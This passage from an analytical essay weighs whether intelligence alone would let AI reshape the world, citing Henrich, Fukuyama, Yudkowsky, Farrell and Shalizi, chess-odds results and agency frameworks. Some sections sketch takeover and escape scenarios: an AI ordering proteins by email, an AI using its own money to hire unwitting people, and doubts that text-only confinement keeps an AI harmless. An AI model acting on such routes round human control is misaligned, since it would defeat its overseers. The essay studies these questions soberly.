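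They therefore focus on stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. With the chemist in her cell, they would accept that she is brilliant and focus on keeping her locked in. The guide says that many limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". Their forecast is thus partly a recommendation, and people could make it false by ignoring the advice and giving AI systems money, passwords and authority. They expect market forces to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes.

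*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects in the early years don't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats slow adoption so far as proof, because adoption could still accelerate suddenly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the name. On the post's reading, Narayanan expects AI systems to be able to replace people in much of their work within a few decades, which would make "normal" a strange word for them. But this criticism of the name doesn't address the claim about speed.

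### From a solution to a water system

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, focuses on the step from knowing a solution to carrying it out. He describes a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want higher bills, unionised water workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and businesses don't want the street dug up. The finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed gangs make money by reselling water at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

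Many cities have overcome opposition to building water systems. Compensating affected workers or raising bills gradually takes skill, and a better planner might succeed more often.

An intelligent system could also look for solutions that need less cooperation. Amodei points out that malaria is hard to eradicate because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after one dose would be much easier to distribute, and a genetic change that wiped out the mosquitoes might need only one or a few central decisions. Mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities because people wanted to buy them. A very cheap household water purifier might spread the same way, without needing government support.

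Fukuyama's other arguments are weaker. He says that designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and that no superintelligence could replace this process with simulation. Engineers already avoid some of those failures by calculating from known physical laws whether a large bridge will stand. He also warns that at 10 per cent annual growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy. But economic growth measures the value of what people produce, and a better medicine can be worth far more than an older one without using more material.

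### If the system can do the other work too

The main reply to the view that intelligence is one input among several is that a sufficiently capable system could supply the other inputs itself. If an AI can run the laboratory, build the factory, manage the company and negotiate with the ministry, it no longer has to wait for people to do those things.

The possibility that an AI could control robots is a serious problem for Kelly's distinction between intelligence and work. Kelly says that an AI must be "embodied in the world" to be useful, and an AI with robots would meet that condition. His point about slow biology still holds, since a robot technician would also have to wait for mice to grow old.

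Amodei already accepts most of the reply. He describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, either through robots or by telling people what to do, and he complains that sceptics imagine only a tool for analysing data. The limits he still accepts would slow any experimenter.

Amodei is more vulnerable to an objection in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter notes that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. Such a limit is plausible for the time each experiment takes, but less clear for the number of experiments needed, which might keep falling as the system gets smarter.

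AI that could build its own products and staff companies would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more in some industries than in others. It would shorten the innovation stage, and a new company staffed mostly by AI could take an old company's customers without waiting for that company to reorganise. This could happen quickly in advertising or software, but a hospital would still need licences, and someone would still be liable for a patient's death. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't remove such external limits by improving its own design, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

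If robots can make and lay the pipes cheaply, that weakens Fukuyama's argument about materials much more than his political argument. The city still has to approve the project, and the water workers' union has even more reason to oppose it if machines do the work.

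## The case that societies, not single minds, transform the world

A city water system like the one in Fukuyama's example draws on pipe-making, germ theory, surveying, accounting and law. No engineer who builds one could have invented all of these, and most could not have invented any. Writers who hold the third position think nearly every human achievement is like this. They attribute the power to transform the world to cumulative culture and the institutions that let strangers use it together. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that people build up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent alone.

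The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi apply a related argument about institutions to AI in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). If these writers are right, knowing how intelligent an AI is does little to help us predict what it will change, just as examining a newborn's brain does little to help us predict whether she will grow up with electricity.

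### From smarter to dominant

The usual argument that a superintelligence would dominate people starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans are smarter, and they now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If being smarter put humans in that position, a system smarter than humans by a similar margin would presumably decide what happens to us.

The claim that greater intelligence brings control over the environment is an inference from one case, humans. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases and finds no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees haven't remade the forest to suit themselves. Something unusual happened with humans, and the dispute is over whether intelligence was the cause.

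In a passage from *Better without AI* that a reader of the post quotes, the writer David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Chapman concludes that something other than better brains must explain the rise in human power. Vinding argues similarly in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans could presumably have learned modern physics if anyone had been there to teach them. He places the great leap between early and modern humans, and attributes it to culture.

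Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Hunter-gatherers cooked and ground their food, made clothes and weapons, and crossed the sea to Australia long before anyone farmed. Human brains may also have changed slightly since farming began. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 claim that human genetic change then became up to a hundred times faster, though he thinks much of it may have involved traits like the ability to digest milk.

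A bigger problem for the objection is that a constant cause can have a late effect. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows by pennies at first and by thousands of dollars much later. If human intelligence lets each generation add a little to what it inherits, we should expect a long quiet period and then a rapid rise. So the timing doesn't rule out intelligence as the cause. But it shows that human intelligence took a very long time to have large effects when it had little to build on, which is a difficulty for the view that a clever mind alone would bring rapid change.

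### What people can do without their culture

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) tested whether humans are simply more intelligent than other apes. The researchers gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or using a person's pointing to find a reward.

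The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children were right about three quarters of the time and the apes only about a third. If humans had more intelligence of every kind, the children should have done better on both.

The toddlers' advantage over apes on social tasks fits Henrich's view that humans are above all good at learning from each other. But toddlers are far from adult intelligence, and many of the apes were several times their age. A fairer comparison would test adults who had not learned from a culture, but nobody can run it because people absorb years of culture before their brains mature. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

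Henrich's evidence about adults comes partly from explorers who lost their supplies. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people were living well. The Yandruwandha had given them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers learned to gather and grind it. According to Henrich, they left out the steps that make nardoo safe, and a substance in it destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. Burke and Wills ate it every day, grew weaker and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

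The explorers would have struggled to work out the recipe, because nardoo filled their stomachs while it harmed them. The Yandruwandha probably didn't know why their method worked either. A much more intelligent mind might have found the answer sooner, but it would still have had to try different preparations and wait for symptoms. The three men were also exhausted before they ate any nardoo. Their story is good evidence that ordinary people depend on local knowledge, but it doesn't show much about what a far better mind could do.

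Henrich also studied what happens when a culture becomes small and isolated. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had only a few thousand people, and their tools were far simpler than those of the mainland. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, and later stopped doing both.

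In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich explains such losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α. But the results vary, with a spread of β, so now and then a learner does better than the person he copied. With N learners, the best performer's skill changes each generation by an average of

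−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement, so skill grows in groups above a certain size and decays in groups below it. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,500. Nobody in the model becomes less intelligent, yet a difficult skill can disappear because too few people are learning it.

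Researchers disagree about whether this happened in Tasmania. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argues that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and that environment explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. The Tasmanians may have given up fish because getting other food was a better use of their time. The model shows that a culture could lose skills this way, but the Tasmanian record doesn't establish that the Tasmanians did.

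### What human evolution can settle

Yudkowsky accepts that numbers and culture explain part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that the more they explain, the less is left for individual intelligence to explain. But he also replies that culture needed intelligence in the first place. If engineers wired chimpanzees together so that skills passed directly between their brains, the chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra. Henrich could agree, since he claims that culture produced most of the gap once people were able to sustain it.

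Yudkowsky also concludes from the fossil record that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from there to us. He admits that these markers are arbitrary, so he also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but only one species has anything like human intelligence.

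Yudkowsky thinks natural selection probably did favour intelligence more and more strongly to some extent, which would hide the growing difficulty, but that this can't explain everything. A mutation that gives its bearers a small reproductive advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations to do so in a population of N. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has about a 6 per cent chance, and needs about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. If better brains had brought only tiny advantages, most of the mutations behind them would have died out and evolution would have stalled.

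This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's argument from the brain's use of energy, because *s* measures reproductive success rather than intelligence. For example, he mentions that being slightly cleverer can bring many more children if everyone wants the cleverest mate.

Henrich's account of culture suggests another explanation for why human brains kept growing. Cooking and other food preparation let human guts shrink, which left more energy for brains. Bigger brains could learn more culture, and as culture grew richer, a still bigger brain would have been useful because there was more to learn from other people. The fossils fit both this account and Yudkowsky's, so we can't use them to work out how much a better brain would achieve without a culture to learn from.

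### Markets, bureaucracies and large models

Farrell and Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and early AI. Simon thought the world is too complicated for people to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough. They also create institutions that divide the work of gathering knowledge and making decisions among many people.

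Such institutions depend on what Farrell and Shalizi call "coarse-grainings", summaries that leave out most of the detail. A baker can respond to a drought on another continent without having heard of it, because the price of flour has gone up. A census lets officials plan schools for children they will never meet. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the economist Brad DeLong's term "anthology intelligence" for what people become when they can use their accumulated knowledge together in this way.

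Every summary leaves out information, and someone usually benefits from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed worse grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was costing them money.

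*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models have more in common with print, markets and bureaucracies than with minds. A model summarises an enormous body of human writing and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers whose ratings shaped the chatbot's answers. The technology could still be important, since print and markets were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

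Farrell and Shalizi apply the idea to bureaucracy. The branches of the American armed forces use such different terminology that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise it. Language models are very good at translating between such vocabularies. A model could also connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida, which nobody has read together.

They also expect new problems. Officials whose careers depend on a model's reports will write their documents to influence the model, as Chinese provincial officials already manipulate their economic statistics. Because developers train models to perform well on average, the models are less reliable on rare cases, which may be the ones a government needs to hear about. Only testing a particular system can show how serious this is.

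Farrell and Shalizi doubt that any AI descended from current technology could replace bureaucracy altogether. Agencies often have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on a single scale, as America's War Production Board did when it weighed military needs against civilian ones. No calculation gives the correct answer, but human officials don't have one either, and an AI could settle for a good enough decision, as they do. It would have more trouble getting the losers to accept the decision, which is the kind of obstacle Fukuyama describes.

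Calling large models a social technology also doesn't tell us how capable AI could become. A physicist who learned most of what she knows from other people can still discover something new. Farrell and colleagues concede that culture depends on individuals who can observe the world, revise their beliefs and innovate, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same. Their judgement that AI was still "very far" from these abilities was about the systems of early 2025, and it could turn out not to hold for later ones.

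In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no individual can. By that standard, superintelligence has already reshaped the world, though slowly. But a company can use only the thinking of its members and their tools. Ten thousand chemists can test many more compounds than one can, but if a problem is too hard for any of them to understand, hiring more chemists like them may not help, whereas a more intelligent mind might.

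### Whether an AI could skip the slow part

People who think intelligence is decisive can accept most of this history and still deny that it limits an AI. One argument is that cumulative culture appeared only after our ancestors crossed a threshold of intelligence, and that there may be higher thresholds we haven't crossed.

Vinding thinks a species can take the most important steps, such as going from no language to language or from no science to science, only once, and that later gains improve on what already exists. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold, because we can't copy skills from one mind to another as AIs might.

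Yudkowsky also gives a good reply to his own argument. The first 1 per cent of knowledge sharing might matter more than the other 99, because it allows knowledge to accumulate at all. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, and a thousand who share everything could still lose to a hundred million who share a little.

History suggests that the first step was not the only large one. People had language for tens of thousands of years before the printing press, and much of the growth in human power came after it. Vinding calls gains of this kind "merely quantitative", but a quantitative gain can be as large as the difference between a campfire and a national power grid. His argument still shows that we can't assume there is another threshold just because humans crossed one. Nobody has established where another threshold would be or what lies beyond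 it.

An AI can also start with knowledge that early humans lacked. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says he would have had far less influence on the world if chimpanzees had raised him. But a language model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People have now written down how to prepare nardoo, and knowing that would have solved much of Burke and Wills's problem.

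But the AI then depends on what people have recorded. Another commenter doubts that a modern language model would have been much use in 1950, even if someone had the code and the computers, because there was no internet to train it on. A lot of practical knowledge is still unwritten, including much of what an experienced nurse or laboratory technician knows. Reading also can't supply what nobody has found out yet, as Kelly argued about ageing.

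The strongest objection to the third position is that many AI systems working together could form a society of their own. In Henrich's model, perfect digital copying would reduce α to zero, so even a tiny group would never lose a skill. But if every copy were identical, β would also be zero, and the group would never make a lucky improvement. To improve, it would have to try different approaches on purpose. Farrell and colleagues similarly propose groups of models with different perspectives that debate each other.

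It is also unclear how much more a larger group would achieve. Yudkowsky has the impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. Perhaps problems keep getting harder, or discoveries have to come in sequence, in which case millions of AI copies would face the same limits. But the cause could instead be that scientists defend old theories until they retire, or that bureaucracies put good researchers on the wrong problems, and AIs might avoid that. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, though he says the sociology of science isn't really his field.

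If AIs could cooperate well, societies rather than single minds would still transform the world, but the transformation would not have to be slow, because AIs would not have to teach each generation from the beginning, as people do. AIs would still need the cooperation of people, who own the land, make the laws and decide what to buy.

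## Whether the argument treats intelligence as magic

Some critics think the case for intelligence as the decisive resource leaves out its most important step, which is explaining how an AI would get past particular obstacles. When they ask, proponents reply that it will be intelligent enough to find a way. That reply gives no mechanism, and if proponents use it for slow laboratories, missing data and hostile governments alike, no limit could count against their claim.

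Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe a mechanism when they explain how an AI could order proteins by email. The charge of treating intelligence as magic applies to their fallback claim that if this plan failed, a superintelligence would probably think of a better one.

### Versions of the charge

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this charge in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which MIT Technology Review published in edited form as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it glow, play church music and display his own *Principia*. Because he can't explain any of this, he can't tell what the phone's limits are. He might assume that it will work forever, as a prism does, or that it can turn lead into gold.

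Brooks thinks people are in the same position with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as versatile as a person. When he questions forecasts about it, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument," he replies, and warns that an argument about a magical technology "can never be refuted".

Newton would also have underestimated the phone, since he would never have guessed that it could find its own position using satellites. If we don't understand how something works, we can underestimate it as easily as overestimate it.

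The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, which he published on his site, Idle Words. He says the imagined AI has all the attributes of God: it is omnipotent, omniscient and either benevolent or the Devil. Anyone who assumes an omnipotent AI doesn't have to explain how it does things.

In a 2017 essay, Kelly compares the belief in superhuman AI to a cargo cult. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on islands in Micronesia. Cults then formed around prayers for the planes to return, and Kelly writes that many islanders were still waiting fifty years later. The islanders were right that the cargo existed, but they knew nothing about the factories and supply lines behind it. The comparison also shows a problem with promises that have no date, since believers can wait for decades without being proved wrong.

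Farrell and Shalizi, in their 2026 paper, trace today's debate to the 1990s and to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity". They complain that forecasters treat AGI less as a technology than as what the investor Marc Andreessen called "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a commentary on their paper, points out that Vinge was certain of a "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" but vague about how it would happen. He listed four routes: superhuman computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

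An idea can come from science fiction, or resemble a religion, and still be true. Jules Verne wrote about a flight to the Moon a century before anyone made one. The serious part of the charge is that the argument lacks a mechanism, and Farrell and Shalizi give a good example. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person said it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway. This is only one remark by an unnamed person, but it leaves out which of the experts' tasks the AI would do, where it would get their information, and who would act on its advice.

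### When "intelligent" explains something

*The Futility of Intelligence*, by the forum user XiXiDu, offers a quick way to find such gaps. The reader replaces "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence about what an AI will do with its superhuman intelligence, then checks whether the sentence is any less informative. XiXiDu thinks it usually isn't.

A commenter replies that this objection would also apply to useful explanations. "The cheetah will win because it is fast" doesn't describe the cheetah's muscles, but it is still informative because it rules out a head start or a lazy opponent as the reason. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers and better weapons.

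Another commenter asks how anyone would know that a general was intelligent and not lucky. If four battles are evenly matched, an average general has a one in sixteen chance of winning them all. Suppose that a brilliant general always wins. If half of all generals are brilliant, there is about a 94 per cent chance that one who has won four out of four is brilliant. If only one in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14 per cent. So "intelligent" can be a real explanation, but its strength depends on how common such ability is and on the general's record, and a system that nobody has built has no record.

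### The chess defence

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the best defence of forecasts that don't specify a mechanism. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but "Kasparov will win" is still a genuine prediction because a draw or a loss would prove it wrong. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns but is confident that they will arrive.

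Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why it is unreasonable to ask for a superintelligence's exact moves. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. So no human could give a superintelligence's full plan, even if the forecast that it would succeed were correct. A companion page, *Vingean uncertainty*, adds that as a program becomes more capable, we become more sure of the result even as we become less sure of its actions.

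This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan. But Yudkowsky also says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, is a good enough planner, and knows the city. There must also be a road to the airport and enough time to drive there, which Yudkowsky can take for granted.

In chess, a forecaster can also rely on fixed rules, on both players seeing the whole board, and on everyone agreeing which positions count as wins. Players have ratings based on many earlier games. The defence gets weaker as fewer of these conditions hold.

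#### Chess with a large handicap

If a chess program starts without some of its pieces, the rules and the information stay the same, but superior skill no longer guarantees a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event that tested the decades-old assumption that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer. Strong players, with an average rating of 2166, faced the chess program Leela, which started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

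The operator of the Leela bots estimates that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even at this handicap. In the usual rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score this fraction of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A grandmaster rated 2600 should therefore score about 76 per cent against Leela when it plays without a rook, and a club player rated 2000 about 9 per cent. These figures are rough, because the estimate depends heavily on one small event and Leela tends to outperform the formula against stronger opponents.

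The time players have to think also matters a great deal. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played Leela with an extra rook in games of about three minutes per player. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5 and was surprised that the rook hadn't helped him more. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Many masters and several grandmasters tried to beat it in fast games, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The operator expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute its opponents have.

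These results support Yudkowsky in one respect, since skill made up for a disadvantage that most people thought was decisive. But nobody could have worked out the size of the effect from Leela's strength in ordinary chess. For example, Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, although the operator thinks a version trained for the two-rook handicap might change this. To predict that Leela will win at a new handicap, a forecaster needs games at that handicap, with similar time limits and opponents. Skill also can't overcome every handicap, since a player with only a king can't checkmate.

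#### A business negotiation

A negotiation has no fixed rules, each side hides information, and either side can walk away. Suppose an AI wants to buy a warehouse for a client who can pay at most £2.5 million. If the owner would accept £2 million, a better negotiator will probably get a lower price. If the owner won't take less than £3 million, persuasion alone won't produce a deal, though a clever buyer might offer a share of future profits or find another warehouse. The AI doesn't know the owner's minimum price at the start. Even after a sale, it may be unclear who did better, because the buyer may have got a low price on a building with a leaking roof.

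Cegłowski uses Stephen Hawking's cat to illustrate the power to refuse. However well Hawking understood cats, he could not have got his into a carrier if it didn't want to go. Most owners can do it with food or a thick towel, but the towel works by physical force rather than intelligence, and a negotiator also needs something to offer or threaten with.

To support a forecast that the AI will get better terms on average, researchers would need a trial with real money at stake. They could randomly assign AI and experienced human negotiators to similar deals, with the same instructions, against owners who are free to leave. To support a forecast that the AI will buy this particular warehouse, they would also need evidence about the warehouse's owner. Either forecast could become outdated if sellers learned to refuse to deal with AI negotiators or hired their own.

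#### A cure by a set date

With an incurable disease, researchers don't know all the relevant biology, can't observe most of what is happening in the body, and can't be sure that a cure is achievable. In Yudkowsky's driving analogy, nobody knows whether there is a road to the airport. The deadline makes the task harder still, because Kelly is right that many experiments on living things have to run at the body's own pace.

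A simple model separates what intelligence can change from what it can't. Suppose the deadline is nine years away, and each round of designing treatments and testing them on patients takes three years. There is time for three rounds. If each round has a probability *p* of producing a cure, the chance of a cure by the deadline is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance is about 27 per cent. If a more intelligent designer raises *p* to 50 per cent, the chance is about 88 per cent. But if one round takes ten years, no cure will arrive in time, whatever *p* is. In reality, researchers learn from each failure, so *p* should rise between rounds, and a very effective treatment might need a shorter trial.

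Someone who predicts a cure for Alzheimer's by 2035 therefore needs evidence about both *p* and the length of a round. The best evidence about *p* would be how often AI-designed treatments work in patients compared with human-designed ones, ideally for diseases that are equally hard to understand. The length of a round depends on how quickly the disease progresses and how soon doctors can measure an improvement. An AI's score on a biology exam is weak evidence about *p* and hardly any evidence about the length of a round.

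### The opposite error

A careful reasoner in 1800 would have wrongly concluded that radio was impossible. He could have listed every known way to send a message, including letters, flags and the semaphore towers that France had recently built, and shown that none of them could carry a voice across an ocean in an instant. His list would have left out radio because nobody yet knew how electricity and magnetism were connected, or that they could travel together as waves.

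A mechanism may exist even if nobody can describe it. Brooks quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admits that he should be wary of it. But someone in 1800 who believed in every marvel would have been right about radio and wrong about perpetual motion machines.

Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook to the alchemists. They would learn that people can turn base metals into gold, but that the gold comes out radioactive and the same knowledge is more useful for destroying cities. The alchemists were right that the change was possible but wrong about the method and what they would gain from it.

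Forecasters are especially likely to get the date wrong when they don't know the mechanism. In a 1988 column, *AI: great expectations*, Brooks cited Edmund Berkeley's 1949 vision of machines as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists as an example of excessive hopes. When he republished the column in 2025, he conceded that the first two had arrived and that Berkeley had been "directionally right". By Brooks's estimates, the machines that now translate multiply about a hundred billion times faster than those Berkeley knew. Berkeley had no way to foresee that increase or the decades of research that went with it, so he could not have known whether or when his machines would arrive.

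The possibility of an unknown mechanism might therefore support the claim that a superintelligence could reshape the world, but it gives much less support to the claim that this would happen within a few years.

### A test for an empty appeal to intelligence

XiXiDu's test of swapping in the word "magic" doesn't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, because "Kasparov will win because he is better at chess" also sounds much the same after the swap. A better test is to change the obstacle and see whether the forecast changes.

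One test is to ask a forecaster to name a result and a date, and to estimate the probability of success. The questioner then makes the task harder by taking away a resource, halving the time or adding a capable opponent, and asks how much the probability falls. A forecaster who is arguing from ability will usually give a lower probability and support it with a record of similar tasks or an account of how the work gets done. If the probability never falls, whatever the change, the forecaster is treating intelligence as magic.

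The forecasts for Leela clearly don't treat intelligence as magic, since they depend on which piece Leela plays without, the time limit and the opponent's rating. Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't either, because he is much less confident when the deadline is shorter.

Yudkowsky's forecast partly avoids treating intelligence as magic, since he is less sure of rapid change in a world with primitive tools. But his confidence hardly drops when a critic rules out the protein plan, which is reasonable only if his other plans don't depend on the same difficult step.

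Sceptics should face the same test with easier tasks. If a sceptic thinks an AI is no more likely to cure a disease when it has its own laboratory, a large budget and thirty years, the sceptic isn't basing that view on the obstacles either.

People can sometimes check an extravagant fear. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether nitrogen nuclei would release enough energy to keep the reaction going, and concluded that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski points out that they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for what a superintelligence could do, so forecasters have to rely on evidence of what greater ability has achieved at tasks people can already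 measure.

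## Whether changing the world takes agency or consciousness

For an AI to get past an obstacle, someone or something has to carry out the plan. Many people assume that the AI would have to do this itself, as an agent, and some assume that it would first have to become conscious. We can't use human history to test these assumptions, because people have intelligence, agency and consciousness all at once, but in other cases some of the three occur without the others.

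### Four cases

| Case | Intelligence | Agency | Consciousness | Means of affecting the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plague bacterium | None | None | Presumably none | Hosts that carry it to others |
| An AI that only answers questions | High | Little | Unknown | People who act on its answers |
| An AI with its own money and accounts | High | High | Unknown | Purchases, messages and hired help |
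| A completely paralysed person | High | Goals but no actions | Yes | None |

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, most of them within about five years. The bacterium behind it had no goal. It multiplied, and ships, rats and fleas carried it from port to port. So an enormous change can happen without anyone intending it. But a pathogen can't aim at a particular city or prepare for a quarantine before it starts. It adapts to obstacles only by natural selection, after many of its variants have failed.

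An AI can change a power grid without controlling it if a government asks it how to prevent power cuts and follows every answer. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. If clients approve every recommendation without reading it, the same trades happen with either adviser. The two differ when a client hesitates, because the first adviser has to wait and may be refused.

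People using an AI can form an agent together with it, even if the AI is not an agent itself. For example, a government sets a goal, the AI proposes plans, engineers carry them out, and someone tells the AI the results before asking the next question. Together they pursue a goal over time and adjust their plans in response to the results.

An AI with its own money and accounts doesn't need anyone to approve each step. It could rent computers, order parts and hire people who never find out who their employer is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so confining an AI to the internet restricts it less than people might think. But a bank can freeze an account and a supplier can turn down an order, so the AI would still depend on people's cooperation.

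Bengio and colleagues also use the example of the paralysed person, writing that someone with locked-in syndrome has "zero affordances", meaning no actions open to them, and so can't affect the world however intelligent they are. Strictly, this is true only of people who can't move at all. Most people with the syndrome can move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a bestselling memoir by blinking one eyelid while a helper recited the alphabet. A person with no way to act, like the chemist in her cell, changes nothing, but a very limited way to communicate and a willing helper can be enough to affect the world. This is a reason to doubt that letting an AI produce only text would make it harmless.

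Changing the world requires some means of affecting it, but it doesn't require agency or consciousness. Agency still matters because a system that has it can keep working towards the same result when its first attempt fails, which a pathogen can't do.

### What agency consists of

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide agency into four properties and grade each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction or oversight.
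- Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, taking into account how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity is how well it can break a difficult goal into smaller ones and balance them.
- Generality is how many kinds of task it can handle.

Their grades for four systems show that these properties can vary separately.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
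|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo played Go better than the best humans, but it could act only on a Go board. Waymo's cars can do fewer kinds of tasks than ChatGPT-3.5, but their mistakes can kill people.

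Efficacy is the closest of the four to power. Its grades work out as a sum. A system that can only observe gets 0. Any other system gets 1 to 3 points for the size of its impact, plus 0 if it acts in a simulation, 1 if it acts only through people, or 2 if it acts directly on physical objects. An adviser with almost complete influence over its followers would therefore score 4, the same as Waymo's car. The scale fits an AI with a bank account less well, because an electronic payment may involve neither a person as intermediary nor a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades only as initial guidance.

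They also stress that the same model can have a very different profile depending on what people connect it to. A company that gives a chatbot a web browser and a credit card makes it more of an agent without making it more intelligent.

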